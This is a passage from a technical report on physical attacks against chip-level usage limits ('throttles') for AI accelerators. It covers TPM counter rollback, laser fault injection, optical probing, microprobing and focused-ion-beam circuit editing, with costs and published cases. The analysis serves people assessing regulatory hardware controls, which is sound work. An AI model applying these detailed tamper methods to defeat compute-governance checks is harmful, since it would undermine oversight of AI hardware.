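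TEE Anchor assumes that attackers cannot get at the organisation's machines. If the organisation is the suspect, its certificate is worthless. A regulator could instead inspect each site and issue the certificates itself, but it would have to extend the scheme to GPUs, since Sakurai's prototype covers only CPUs. If someone later fits an interposer or moves the server, the certificate stays valid until the issuer revokes it. The regulator would therefore also need seals, cameras, repeat visits or an enclosure that erases the keys when opened. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group that keeps a shared register of where machines are, already uses witnesses and tamper-evident radio tags. Sakurai criticises those measures as costly, but they are closer to what a regulator would need.

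### Rolling back a counter

A counter that tracks how much of a licence is left is useful only if the owner cannot set it back. In *Hello Again*, published in November 2026, Werling, Prein and colleagues tested how well laptops and desktop PCs protect a similar counter.

In many PCs, the TPM is software that runs inside the processor rather than a separate chip. It stores its records, including a count of wrong PINs, on a flash chip elsewhere on the board. By default, after 32 wrong guesses at a Windows PIN, the TPM allows only one more every ten minutes, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes 69 days. Encryption and a checksum keep an attacker from reading or editing the count, but not from restoring a complete old copy of the records.

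Some flash chips contain a replay-protected counter, which should only go up. The processor increases the counter whenever the records change and, at the next start, compares it with a number inside the encrypted records. An old copy of the records has the wrong number, so the processor rejects it.

Restoring an old copy was enough on two of the nine computers in the study, both AMD desktops whose flash chips had no replay-protected counter. The other seven detected the old copy. The researchers then built a low-cost interposer around a $5 microcontroller board and placed it between the processor and the flash chip. They found two ways to defeat the counters. A voltage glitch made one manufacturer's flash chips reveal the key that authenticates the count, so the interposer could report any count. AMD's processors also sent the command to increase the counter without checking afterward that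 it had gone up, so the interposer could discard the command.

On an AMD laptop, the time to try every four-digit PIN fell from 69 days to 40 hours. On an Intel laptop with a six-digit PIN protecting its encrypted disk, the time to try every PIN fell from 19 years to 20 days. None of the manufacturers had committed to fixing the underlying flaws by publication. Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits.

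The consequences would be worse for a usage allowance, because the owner would not have to guess anything. Petrie's example licence lasts a little under six days. If the meter kept its record on an external flash chip and the owner could restore an earlier copy, one licence would last as long as the accelerator did, with a restart every six days. Someone would have to unsolder each flash chip to fit an interposer. At an hour per board, 10,000 boards would take five people about a year, which is well within a firm's budget.

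Werling and colleagues also found that the counters they tested return to zero after about 4.3 billion increases, which took four to six weeks of continuous commands to reach. This matters little for PINs, but if a manufacturer used such a counter to block old firmware, every old version would become valid again. The researchers found no product that does this, and a counter made of fuses, like the H100's, cannot return to zero.

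If a designer keeps a throttle's licence records on an outside chip instead of in fuses, the accelerator should assume the owner can drop or repeat any message to or from that chip. The owner benefits from dropping a message that records usage, so the accelerator should stop until it receives an authenticated reply with the new count. The owner also benefits from repeating a message that grants an allowance, so each grant should answer a fresh random number, as in design C.

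### What stays exposed on an AI accelerator

None of these attacks reads the main memory of an accelerator like the H100, because that memory is stacked inside the package. Opening the package and keeping the chip working takes far more skill and better equipment than fitting an interposer. Other connections still leave the package:

| Connection | What crosses it | What the owner could try |
|---|---|---|
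| Server processor to its memory | The processor's secrets, including Intel attestation keys | Forge the processor's half of an attestation |
| Server processor to GPU | Data, commands, attestation requests and perhaps licences | Read, drop or repeat messages |
| GPU to GPU | Parts of the model and intermediate results | Read data, or hide how many GPUs work together |
| GPU board to its flash chip | Firmware, settings and perhaps a meter's record | Restore old contents |

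Links between chips are easier to protect than memory because each end needs only one running count of messages to recognise a repeat, whereas memory needs a separate count for every block. Manufacturers are willing to add this protection, as Intel's servers show. Johnson and colleagues note that the link between two Intel processors is exposed outside the package, and they specify encryption with integrity and replay protection for SGX traffic on it. The same design gave up integrity and replay protection for memory.

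External memory may also return to AI servers through CXL, a standard for attaching memory over a link so that several machines can share it. In the student thesis *Analyzing the Security Implications of the CXL.mem Protocol*, Boje experiments with making two addresses point to the same memory location over such a link. Accelerators that keep protected data in shared memory could have the same weaknesses as today's servers.

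A bus attack on the server's memory would not lift the limit in designs A, B and C, because the accelerator itself makes the decisive check. The attack would break a cheaper design that some regulators may find tempting, in which a meter runs in the TEE of the server's main processor and needs no new hardware. An owner could carry it out with a published method and less than $1,000 of equipment.

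## Opening the package and attacking with light

In 2002 Skorobogatov and Anderson used a $30 second-hand camera flash to change single bits in a microcontroller's 68 bytes of working memory (*Optical Fault Induction Attacks*). They removed the chip's package, taped the flash to the microscope of a probing station, and shone the light through a hole in aluminium foil to keep it off neighbouring memory cells. Depending on which part of a cell the light hit, it turned a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. The $30 does not include the probing station, which ENISA now prices at between €10,000 and €200,000 for this type of machine.

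### How light flips a bit

A switched-off transistor blocks current because its junction holds almost no free charge. A photon with enough energy frees an electron there. If enough photons arrive together, the transistor conducts for a moment as if it were switched on. The memory cells that Skorobogatov and Anderson attacked store each bit in a pair of circuits that keep each other in the same state. Briefly switching on one transistor flips the pair into the opposite state, where it stays. In other circuits the disturbance is temporary, but it can still corrupt a value as a voltage glitch does. The light affects only the area under the beam.

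Freeing an electron in silicon takes 1.12 electronvolts (eV). The energy of a photon in eV is 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, which gives 2.33 eV for green light at 532 nm and 1.17 eV for infrared at 1,064 nm. Silicon absorbs green light close to the surface. An infrared photon at 1,064 nm has barely enough energy to free an electron, so much of this light travels through hundreds of micrometres of silicon before it is absorbed.

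A chip's transistors lie near its front surface, under layers of metal wiring and often a metal shield. The back is plain silicon, so attackers can shine an infrared laser through it. Skorobogatov and Anderson warned in 2002 that this route would defeat metal shields.

### Getting to the silicon

In an ordinary plastic package, the chip sits face up on a copper plate, and thin wires connect its front to the pins. To open the package from the front, an attacker dissolves the plastic with acid or mills it away. Milling can break the wires or scratch the circuit.

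Ledger Donjon is the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets (small devices that protect cryptocurrency keys). In *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory* (2020), its researcher Hériveaux described opening a chip made by Microchip from both sides. He milled the front until the remaining plastic was thin enough to see through, then finished with a scalpel. This exposed the metal shield but tore off the wires and ruined the chip. From the back, he milled down to the copper plate, removed it, and scraped off the glue underneath with a scalpel and a wooden toothpick. The main risk was milling too deep. His laser was strong enough that he didn't need to thin the silicon, which was a quarter of a millimetre thick.

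Acid can also expose a circuit while it is running. *Tamper Resistance* describes how Skorobogatov combined etching with masking in 2018 to uncover a battery-powered chip that used wires in epoxy to detect tampering.

ENISA adds points for the package if the manufacturer has declared it part of the product under evaluation. Its worked example is a simple laser attack on the same vulnerable chip in three packages:

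| Effort to open | Typical packages | Extra points (identification/exploitation) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most smartcards, standard plastic packages | 0/0 | 18 |
| Medium | One package glued on top of another, wires that are hard to reconnect | 1/2 | 21 |
| High | Chips glued together that cannot work apart, a mesh that the chip monitors | 2/4 | 24 |

Even in the hardest of these packages, the chip scores one point below the moderate band. ENISA considers the methods for preparing packages and judging their difficulty less mature than those for side channels and faults.

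### What a large accelerator adds

The construction of a data-centre GPU helps the attacker in one respect, even though the GPU seems to belong in the bottom row of that table. The processor is a flip chip, mounted face down, so its back points upwards, under the heatsink or a metal heat spreader. ENISA counts flip chips approached from the back as low effort. On the H100, the memory stacks sit beside the processor on a shared silicon base. (This base is also called an interposer, but it is a permanent part of the package, not an attacker's board.) An attacker can therefore remove the heatsink and aim at the processor without touching the memory.

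AMD's MI300 accelerators stack compute dies on top of other dies. Putting the security processor in the lower layer of such a design would make this a high-effort attack, because the attacker would have to send light through the upper die and its metal wiring, or separate the two dies and reconnect thousands of tiny contacts. Separating the H100's processor from its memory would be equally hard, but an attacker who only wants to reach the processor doesn't need to.

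Heat is a bigger obstacle. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its silicon weighs about 1.5 grams. Without cooling, the silicon would heat up by 100 °C in roughly 0.15 seconds at that power. Laboratories that debug powerful processors cool them through a transparent diamond window or with sprayed liquid, which adds to the cost. An attacker could instead attack during start-up, when most of the chip is idle, and put the heatsink back afterwards. The chip then has to survive years of full load, so the attacker would want to avoid thinning the silicon, because thinner silicon is more likely to crack and spreads heat less well.

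Finding the target also takes longer. Hériveaux's chip measured 2.2 square millimetres and an H100 measures about 814, so a laser scan in equally fine steps would cover more than 360 times as many positions. An infrared image of the layout, or a map of where the chip is active during a signature check, would narrow the search.

The beam is also wide compared with modern transistors. The Carlos III University of Madrid's *LASER Fault Injection (lFI) Equipment* describes the university's laser bench, whose smallest spot is about 1.3 micrometres across. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 98 per square micrometre on average, so a spot that size covers about 130. Better lenses would not help much, because a beam cannot be focused to a point much smaller than its wavelength. An attacker on a modern chip therefore disturbs many neighbouring transistors rather than a chosen one. This is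 precise enough for many attacks, as Hériveaux found with Microchip's next product.

### Three generations of one Microchip part

In 2020, Hériveaux opened the ATECC508A, a chip that stores secrets for other devices. It had no public security certificate, but it regulated its own core voltage, and his voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses did not work on it. He guessed that a single check in its firmware determined whether it would output a secret. To find when that check ran, he compared the chip's power use during allowed and refused reads.

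His equipment then fired 343,617 laser pulses in a day at random points over the program memory. In 1,546 cases the chip reported success and returned data, but never the secret he had stored. He concluded that a stray fault had probably made the chip generate a new key and overwrite the secret. After he refined the aim, he read the secret from a fresh chip in under two minutes. The whole project took less than a month, and the laser destroyed two chips.

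Microchip's replacement, the ATECC608A, appeared to use the same silicon with stronger firmware. It checked permission twice and compared two readings of the secret. In *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections*, Hériveaux (2021) found that a laser pulse aimed at the settings memory could turn the byte being read into zero, with a 97% chance of success. One byte in that memory marked the data as secret. He did not need to target a single transistor, because zeroing the whole byte was enough.

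His first complete attack used four pulses in one command. It worked 79.8% of the time, but the data came out encrypted because the chip used the same setting to decide whether to decrypt. Leaving out two of the pulses fixed this and raised the success rate to 93.7%. He believed equipment costing less than $10,000 would be enough.

The second permission check added little protection because his fault was so reliable. The first pulse alone worked 95.8% of the time, and having to fool both checks reduced his success rate by only about two percentage points.

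*Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) reports that Microchip's next attempt, the ATECC608B, also ran new firmware on the old silicon, and describes three more vulnerabilities in it. The makers of a throttle could face the same difficulty, since a firmware update can add checks but cannot repair memory that a laser can reliably corrupt.

### Two attacks from 2026

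More recent targets had defences against lasers. The TROPIC01, a secure element from the Czech company Tropic Square, has laser detectors. The company publishes most of the chip's design but keeps the detectors' design secret. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes an attack on the chip's signature check, the same kind of check that protects the limit in design A.

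The researchers began on samples whose detectors they could switch off. They saw from the published code that the signature check ends in a single comparison. They fired one pulse in the last ten microseconds of the check, and the chip accepted an invalid signature. One such fault let them install altered firmware, and another at the next start made the chip run it. The chip keeps the altered firmware after the first fault, so an attacker can work on the two faults separately. Together they took about an hour on average. With the detectors on, the attack still worked from some positions, and the researchers could inject faults without setting off any alarm. The first success came about a month after the project began.

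Tropic Square confirmed that all production chips in the field are affected. It proposed switching off the mode in which the chip accepts updates, but the researchers used an extra fault to get the chip back into that mode. The extra fault worked nearly 90% of the time, and the whole attack still took less than an hour.

The researchers could run their own firmware on the chip, but this did not immediately give them its best-protected secrets, which sit behind a hardware barrier that the main processor cannot cross. They spent a month trying to get past the barrier and failed. Tropic Square then found a way through, and once the researchers knew that one existed, they found vulnerabilities that also let them through. The barrier delayed the attack, but the month of failed attempts was poor evidence that it would hold.

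The second target was a hardware wallet shaped like a bank card, made by Tangem. It contains a Samsung secure element certified at EAL6+, a level that requires resistance to attackers with high attack potential. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes resetting the card's password with a single laser pulse. The card seemed to record each fault it detected, and the test cards died after roughly 256 detected faults. The researchers built a circuit that monitored the card's power use to detect when a memory write began, then cut the power before the write finished. This extended a card's life under attack from a few minutes to more than a day. The same method could work against a throttle that shuts down after a set number of alarms.

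The laboratory cost about $250,000. Once the researchers had the right settings, the attack worked every time, though they describe only three cards. Each card took about two hours. The attack would score roughly 20 to 24 points on ENISA's scale, far below the high band. The certificate covered Samsung's chip, but the weak check was in Tangem's own firmware.

Ledger sells competing wallets, so its account of the danger warrants some care. The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw* (2026) reports that Tangem called the risk to users "virtually non-existent" because a thief would need the card, a costly laboratory and expert skills. That defence is reasonable for a wallet in someone's pocket, but it would be a poor one for a throttle, because the throttle's owner already has the chip and may be able to pay for the laboratory and the experts.

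A laser is more useful against a throttle if its effect lasts. The altered TROPIC01 firmware needs a fresh pulse at every start, and keeping a microscope over each of 10,000 GPUs is impractical. A laser is better suited to jobs an attacker has to do only once, such as stealing an attestation key or changing a permanent setting. Design C is also harder to attack with a laser, which has to be aimed at each security block in turn, while a voltage glitch may reach thousands at once. At one block a second, 10,000 blocks would take nearly three hours, and they would all lock again when the power went off.

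### Reading a chip by reflected light

Attackers can also use a laser to watch a circuit without disturbing it. In optical probing, they shine infrared light through the back of the chip and measure how much is reflected. When a transistor switches, its charge changes slightly, which changes the strength of the reflection. The laser usually has a wavelength of around 1,300 nm, at which photons have too little energy to free charge in silicon.

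If the attacker holds the beam still, the reflection shows the signal at one point over time, much as a needle on a wire would. Scanning the beam across the chip produces a map of every place that switches at a chosen frequency, which helps the attacker find the right circuit. The changes in the reflection are tiny, so the attacker usually has to average over many repetitions of the same operation, which takes longer if the chip handles a secret only once per start-up.

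In 2017 Shahin Tajik, Heiko Lohrke, Jean-Pierre Seifert and Christian Boit used optical probing to read decrypted data as it left the decryption circuit of a Xilinx Kintex-7, a programmable chip that decrypts its configuration when it starts. They did not thin or polish the silicon, and an optical resolution of about one micrometre was enough for a chip made with 28 nm technology. They estimated that an attacker would need fewer than ten working days to find and analyse the relevant circuits.

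They used a failure-analysis microscope, which chipmakers use to look for defects. ENISA puts new tools of this kind in its bespoke category, which starts at €200,000, but an attacker can rent time on one instead. Keysight's *Security Highlight* gives a rate of $400 to $600 an hour, including an operator, for an ion-beam system, another failure-analysis machine. At that rate, ten eight-hour days would cost $32,000 to $48,000, which is too much for most hobbyists but trivial for a firm.

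The attack suggests that accelerators could also be vulnerable, because they are flip chips like the Kintex-7. But the method might not work on an H100, where a spot of the same size would cover several times as many transistors and mix their signals.

### Laser benches for the price of a phone

A professional bench combines a pulsed laser, a microscope, an infrared camera that can image through silicon, and motors that move the beam in steps smaller than a micrometre. Cheaper benches lack some of these parts.

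Ledger Donjon's *Mounting a low-cost laser bench* (2022) describes a second bench that the laboratory built to repeat attacks it had already found. The new bench used two simple lenses in a 3D-printed holder instead of a microscope. The laser spot grew to about ten micrometres, enough to cover some 7,700 transistors on an H100. The bench also used an ordinary camera, which could not see through silicon. The laser was still a professional model and the most expensive part.

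Hobbyists then found a way to avoid that expense. A green laser pointer makes its beam from infrared light at 1,064 nm, and in a cheap one most of the infrared comes out unconverted. The security company NetSPI put a $9 pointer on an open-source microscope and called the result RayV Lite. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser based processor hacking* prices the whole tool at $500 or less. *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection* reports a similar price for the Finnish company's rig. Keysight puts home-built systems at under €1,000, including one whose builder used it to attack the RP2350.

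These tools are much weaker than the price comparison suggests. In NetSPI's *Pew Pew, Precisely*, the pointer's 95-milliwatt infrared beam needs 0.44 microseconds to deliver the 42 nanojoules that the team was aiming for. A two-watt professional laser would deliver the same energy in 21 nanoseconds. The test chip ran at 16 MHz, so the pointer's pulse would have lasted seven clock cycles, and the team replaced the chip's clock with one they could pause during the pulse. On a 2 GHz processor the pulse would last 880 cycles, and an attacker cannot pause a clock that the processor generates internally.

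NetSPI tested chips made with 180 nm technology and expects attacks on denser chips to need more power or better optics. Its tool can produce basic infrared images, but not at the resolution of a professional microscope. The attacker still has to open the package and find the target.

Cheap benches matter most after someone with a good laboratory has found an attack. A firm could use one expensive bench to find the right spot and several simple ones to repeat the attack, provided a coarse beam is enough. But a firm attacking a large fleet could afford expensive benches throughout. If attacking each accelerator took two hours, as it does for a Tangem card, ten $250,000 benches could process 10,000 accelerators in 12 weeks of round-the-clock work. The benches would cost $2.5 million, less than the $3 million lost if the work ruined just 1% of the accelerators, at $30,000 each.

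## Microprobing, circuit editing and imaging

Microprobing and circuit editing are invasive attacks. Microprobing uses a fine needle to read a signal inside the chip or force it to a chosen value, while circuit editing rewires the chip with a focused ion beam (FIB). Both require a map of the circuit, so the attacker first photographs the chip layer by layer. An edit is permanent, unlike a glitch or a laser pulse, so an accelerator with an edited throttle would stay unlocked through every restart.

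### From the package to the wire

In 1999 Kömmerling and Kuhn, in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, described how a smartcard pirate's laboratory worked:

1. Acid dissolves the package. The attacker glues the bare chip into a test package and reconnects its contacts, so that it still runs.
2. The attacker photographs a spare chip through a microscope, strips off a layer of metal and photographs what lies beneath.
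3. On the photographs, they trace the lines between the memory and the processor to find the data bus, which carries all the stored data.
4. A laser removes a tiny patch of the chip's glass coating above each bus line.
5. The attacker lowers a tungsten needle with a tip less than 0.1 micrometres wide onto a line and records the signal while the chip runs.

A smartcard's bus usually had more than 20 lines, and attackers had only two to four needles, so they repeated the same transaction many times, recorded different lines each time and combined the recordings. To read the whole memory, they damaged the circuit that lets a program jump from one place to another. The processor then stepped through every address in order and put the contents on the bus. Some programmers tried to make tampering harder by having the card compute a checksum of its entire memory after each reset, but this also put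 the contents on the bus, so attackers could record them without damaging the circuit.

Those chips had features of half a micrometre or more and only two layers of metal. On a modern accelerator, the needle's tip is wider than the finest wires, which lie under more than ten layers of metal. Attackers therefore use a FIB to drill down to the wire, fill the hole with metal and deposit a pad on top, several micrometres wide, where a needle can land.

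A FIB can also change what the circuit does, for example by permanently connecting the output of a licence check to the voltage that means "valid". Chip designers use the same technique to test a correction before they pay for new chips. According to *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), a tutorial abstract, designers can alter copper wiring, remove transistors and run the edited chip in a complete system.

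### Why the map takes longest

Reconstructing the circuit usually takes more time and skill than reaching the wire. *Tamper Resistance* notes that anyone can now rent the microscopes and buy the reconstruction software, but skilled reverse engineers are scarce. In the 1990s, the memory, processor and bus were easy to tell apart in a photograph. By about 2010, layout software was scattering the gates of most security chips so thoroughly that few features stood out.

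In 2020, Chinese laboratories charged about 30 cents a gate to reverse engineer a chip, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates. At that rate, reverse engineering all of an H100, with 80 billion transistors and roughly four transistors to a gate, would cost $6 billion. But an attacker needs only the throttle, and one of the security blocks in Petrie's design C has fewer than 40,000 transistors, which would cost about $3,000 to reverse engineer. The real price would be higher, because the 2020 rate was for chips with much larger features and someone would first have to find the block. Petrie suggests making several different physical layouts of the same block, which would force the attacker to map each one.

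Thermal cameras can help with the search by detecting spots that warm and cool in time with a signal the attacker controls. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) puts the cost of such equipment at around $200,000 and says it can work without exposing the silicon.

*Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) gives an idea of how much an attacker saves by knowing a chip's layout. It describes an attack that uses a laser to image the values stored in a chip's registers, which lets an attacker read all the shares of a masked AES key. Renting the equipment would cost $325 for 65 minutes if the layout were known and the key had three shares. If the layout were unknown, the rental would cost $7,200 for 24 hours, even with only two shares, because the attacker would have to image the entire chip.

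Commercial circuit-editing services avoid having to map a chip by asking customers for its layout files. Eurofins EAG (2020), which runs such a service, says these files help it find features below the surface. An attacker who steals the files, or a state that can demand them from the manufacturer, avoids most of the months of work needed to map the chip.

Machine learning may also reduce the work. *Failure Analysis in the AI Era*, a set of slides by Chambers, an NVIDIA vice-president, describes software, written by generative AI, that uses neural networks to spot defects in electron microscope images. Recovering an unknown circuit is harder than spotting defects in a known one, but both tasks start with more images than people can inspect by eye.

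### Pay-TV pirates and hired laboratories

Pay-TV pirates made a business of invasive attacks. Broadcasters gave each subscriber a smartcard that computed the keys for decrypting the channels. Many systems used one secret for all their cards, so a pirate who extracted it could sell any number of copied cards. *Tamper Resistance* traces much of the early effort to 1993, when a broadcaster encrypted the UK satellite signal that had brought *Star Trek* to viewers across Europe. Viewers in Germany could not buy a legal subscription at any price, and many computer science students there and elsewhere started looking for weaknesses.

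The industry first stored spare keys and algorithms in each card and activated them by radio whenever pirate cards appeared. Pirates got around this by reading out the whole memory in advance. The industry then moved the cryptography into dedicated circuits, which the pirates would have to reconstruct gate by gate. The first version put these circuits on a separate chip, and hackers tapped the wire between the two chips.

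By the late 1990s, some pirates were paying commercial laboratories to reconstruct chips. These laboratories mostly examined chips for evidence of patent infringement, which is legal, and many were in Canada, where copying pay-TV cards was not a crime until 2002. A firm that wants to break a throttle can likewise hire a laboratory instead of building one, if it finds a country where the work is legal.

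Sony's PlayStation 2 gives a rough idea of the budget. Starting in 2000, Sony used a cryptographic exchange between the console's graphics chip and small chips in its accessories to keep out rival manufacturers, who needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up. A company with 5,000 throttled accelerators at $30,000 each has $150 million worth of hardware, so it could justify spending as much as those rivals did, but several years would be too long to wait.

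Kömmerling and Kuhn saw pirates repeatedly use an expensive invasive attack to learn how a card worked, then develop a cheap non-invasive one that anyone could repeat in seconds. The Xbox One attack followed the same course, from electron microscope images of the boot code to a circuit board costing a few dollars.

### Protective meshes and the attack on Infineon

In 1995 the chipmaker STM began covering its smartcard chips with a mesh, a thin sensor line that zigzags across the top metal layer. If the line is broken or shorted, the chip detects it at the next power-up and overwrites its keys. Attackers have several ways around a mesh:

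- They can work while the power is off, when the mesh senses nothing. They drill between its lines, insulate the hole and bring the signal up through it.
- They can add a detour for the sensor line, then cut away the part it no longer needs.
- They can hold the line at the expected voltage with a needle, though the contact is fragile. Some manufacturers run real signals through several lines to prevent this.
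- They can come in from the back of the chip, which the mesh does not cover. Kömmerling and Kuhn warned of this in 1999, when they thought pirates had probably not tried it yet.

In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky used a detour to attack a family of Infineon security chips that included TPMs and licensing chips for Microsoft's Xbox 360. He had spent ten years as a chip designer and reverse engineer at the pay-TV company NDS, according to his slides for *Security Failures In Secure Devices* (2008).

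GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) reports that Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies each, stripped them layer by layer and stacked images of the layers in Photoshop. On an intact chip, he then bridged the mesh and made holes three micrometres wide through it. Infineon encrypted the data in most of the chip, but instructions inside the processing core had to be unencrypted to run. He placed his needles on the bus there and recorded the code. He said he could read any key or secret on the chip.

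GCN reports that the project took six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, puts it at about nine months. Xakep (2010) reports that Tarnovsky owned a FIB workstation, which cost a quarter of a million dollars second-hand. LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* mentions a microscope at around $70,000. The microscope is probably a separate machine, and an attacker would need the FIB to make the holes in the mesh.

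Once he had worked out the method, Tarnovsky needed six or seven hours for each additional chip. The attack would score roughly 29 to 32 points under ENISA's current tables, depending on how many chips he used up. That is about the threshold of the high band and well above the 19 points for the Xbox One attack. Repeating the attack accounts for 13 of those points, because each chip again requires an expert and a FIB.

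A mesh would protect an accelerator less well than it would a smartcard, because the accelerator is mounted face down and the mesh would be underneath while the attacker worked on the exposed back. *Tamper Resistance* suggests that security circuits on a large chip don't need a shield because they can hide among billions of other transistors, but hiding them adds only to the cost of identifying them.

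### What the equipment costs

A hobbyist can afford a basic probing station. *Low Cost Chip Microprobing* (Dexter and Nohl, 2012) describes one with an old microscope for €2,000, a positioner for €300 and about €120 of other parts. In 1999 Kömmerling and Kuhn put professional stations at tens of thousands of dollars, or over $100,000 for the best, which broadly fits the range ENISA uses today.

Rental prices for FIBs vary with what they include. In *Putting the “verifier” on the same chip as the GPU*, an online discussion about AI chip security, one participant gives university rates of $100 to $350 an hour and says that the University of Washington will supply an operator for $165 an hour. Keysight's figure of $400 to $600 an hour also includes an operator.

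| Equipment or service | To buy | To rent or hire |
|---|---|---|
| Probing station | €2,420 home-made; over $100,000 for the best | – |
| Focused ion beam | $250,000 second-hand in 2010; ENISA puts high-end machines above €200,000 | $100 to $600 an hour |
| Thermal imaging | About $200,000 | – |
| Optical probing | At least $1 million | About $300 an hour |
| Reverse engineering | – | 30 cents a gate in 2020, for smartcards |

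At these rental rates, seven hours on a FIB, as in Tarnovsky's attack, would cost $700 to $4,200. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) estimates that FIB attacks cost $100,000 or more. That figure is higher because it allows for specialists and the rest of a laboratory as well as the machine. The survey also found that such attacks had succeeded against simpler systems, but found little public evidence of success against the main chips in phones.

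### Whether anyone can edit an advanced chip

Petrie relies on the fine features of modern chips as one defence. Manufacturers now make AI accelerators on processes below 7 nm, which Petrie argues is finer than most common FIBs can resolve. A sceptical participant in the online discussion adds that an attacker would have to reach fine wires deep inside the chip without damaging the layers above.

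The participant who quoted the rental rates disagrees. Gallium beams, the common type, can make edits as small as about 7 nm, and helium beams, which cost three to five times as much to use, can go down to 1 or 2 nm. An attacker can reach the transistors through the back of the chip without crossing the wiring. The participant estimates that one edit takes less than an hour of machine time and about a day of preparation, and probably costs under $1,000 in total.

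Petrie's comparison is misleading in one respect, because "7 nm" names a manufacturing process, not the width of anything on the chip. According to the discussion, the distance from one wire to the next in a 3 nm process is 24 nm. TSMC makes the H100 on a somewhat older and coarser process, so a 7 nm beam could fit between its wires, though with little room for error.

Damage limits circuit editing too, as well as the beam's width, because ions continue into the material and can damage transistors below the cut. A lower-energy beam does less damage but gives a poorer image, which makes it harder for the operator to see where to cut. *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022) describes a compromise. The researchers opened the back of the chip with a beam at 5,000 electronvolts, added a protective layer, and then made the edit at 30,000 electronvolts.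 The transistors' behaviour changed only slightly, and they used the method to edit a chip made on a 7 nm process.

*FinFET Transistor Output Drive Performance Modification by Focused Ion Beam* (2020) reports that another team had already cut away half of a transistor structure from below on a 12 nm chip. The change fixed a timing fault, and the edited units closely matched the designers' model predictions.

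Evidence at 5 nm and below is weaker. *PFIB Delayering– Nanoprobing Workflow on 5nm FinFET device* (2022) and *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* show that laboratories can put needles on chosen points in 5 nm and 2 nm circuits. But both papers describe defect analysis, and the 5 nm work involved stripping away layers of the chip, whereas an attacker has to leave the rest of the chip working.

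Chip companies seem to be editing such chips. Haimson's *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow* presents work on advanced processes at Annapurna Labs, the Amazon company that designs its AI chips. Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* advertises a machine for editing "today's leading-edge devices". Neither gives a success rate, and Thermo Fisher sells the machine it describes. Still, a good laboratory with the layout files could probably make a single edit on an H100, since the chip's process is only one generation beyond the published 7 nm edit.

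The $1,000 estimate is much less convincing as the price of an attack. It assumes a day of preparation, a figure taken from work on the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller. It also leaves out the cost of finding the target and of failed attempts. If one edit in ten ruined a $30,000 accelerator, the average loss would be $3,000 per attempt, three times the price of the edit. These sums are still small for a firm and negligible for a state.

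One edit at the right place could be enough for throttle designs A and B, but in design C the attacker has to disable most of the blocks. With 10,000 blocks, every chip would need more than 5,000 edits. At an hour each, they would take about seven months of continuous work and cost at least $500,000 in rent, far more than the accelerator is worth. Even if each edit had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, fewer than one chip in 100 would survive them all.

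That protection disappears if the blocks share a wire. Manufacturers have to test chips before selling them, and a single signal that unlocks all 10,000 blocks would be a convenient way to do it. *Tamper Resistance* describes test circuits as a common target. Factories often disable these circuits by blowing a fuse, but attackers have found the fuse and bridged it with two needles. Design C therefore needs a way to test each block separately, or with real licences.

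An attacker may also find an easier target. The participant who argues that circuit editing is cheap calls it the most advanced invasive attack they can think of, and suggests reading out an authentication key instead. Extracting the key can be worthwhile even if it destroys the chip. A thief gains little from a phone's key if the phone no longer works, but the owner of a destroyed accelerator could use its key to sign false attestations until a regulator learned of the destruction. The participant also proposes replacing the separate security chip on the H100's circuit board that checks the contents of the flash memory. This would not by itself defeat a check inside the GPU.

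### Power wiring on the back

Chipmakers are moving power wiring to the back of the chip to leave more room for signals on the front. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that all leading manufacturers plan to offer this at 2 nm and below. TSMC's version is part of its A16 process, which appears in VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026).

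With this design, the transistors lie between two stacks of metal. Thermo Fisher points out that thinning the silicon from behind would destroy the power connections. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, an abstract from October 2026, says that the most important optical methods of finding faults will stop working because light can no longer reach the transistors. Infrared laser attacks from the back would face the same barrier. From the front, more than ten layers of metal leave few places to drill, and most of the local wiring is in the lowest layer.

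Engineers are replacing the optical methods with electron beams, which can read signals without touching the wires. An electron beam needs a clear line of sight, so someone must first cut a hole with a FIB. The chip must also run inside a vacuum chamber, where cooling is difficult. Chambers expects access to the transistors to become much harder and more limited, and to require both repackaging and editing the chip.

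Manufacturers can still examine such chips, though it is harder. Senger, Posada and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery*, describe Intel's procedure for finding faults in them. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) covers the analysis of a 2 nm design, including a new way to remove material through the power wiring. Ke, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Die Level Fault Isolation*, presented electron-beam probing of an A16 device. These teams have layout files, test equipment and as many spare chips as they need. None of the three papers shows an outsider changing a circuit and then running the chip for years.

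Power wiring on the back should therefore protect the next generations of accelerators from most firms for some time, though states that control a chip manufacturer can still reach the circuits. It does not protect the H100s already sold. The protection will also weaken as toolmakers develop ways to reach the circuits for their main customers, the chip companies, which need that access to correct their own designs. Chambers asks designers to add "signal risers", which bring buried signals up to where a probe can reach them. A throttle's designers would have to keep risers out of the security blocks and accept that those circuits will be harder to debug.

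## One chip attacked with five budgets

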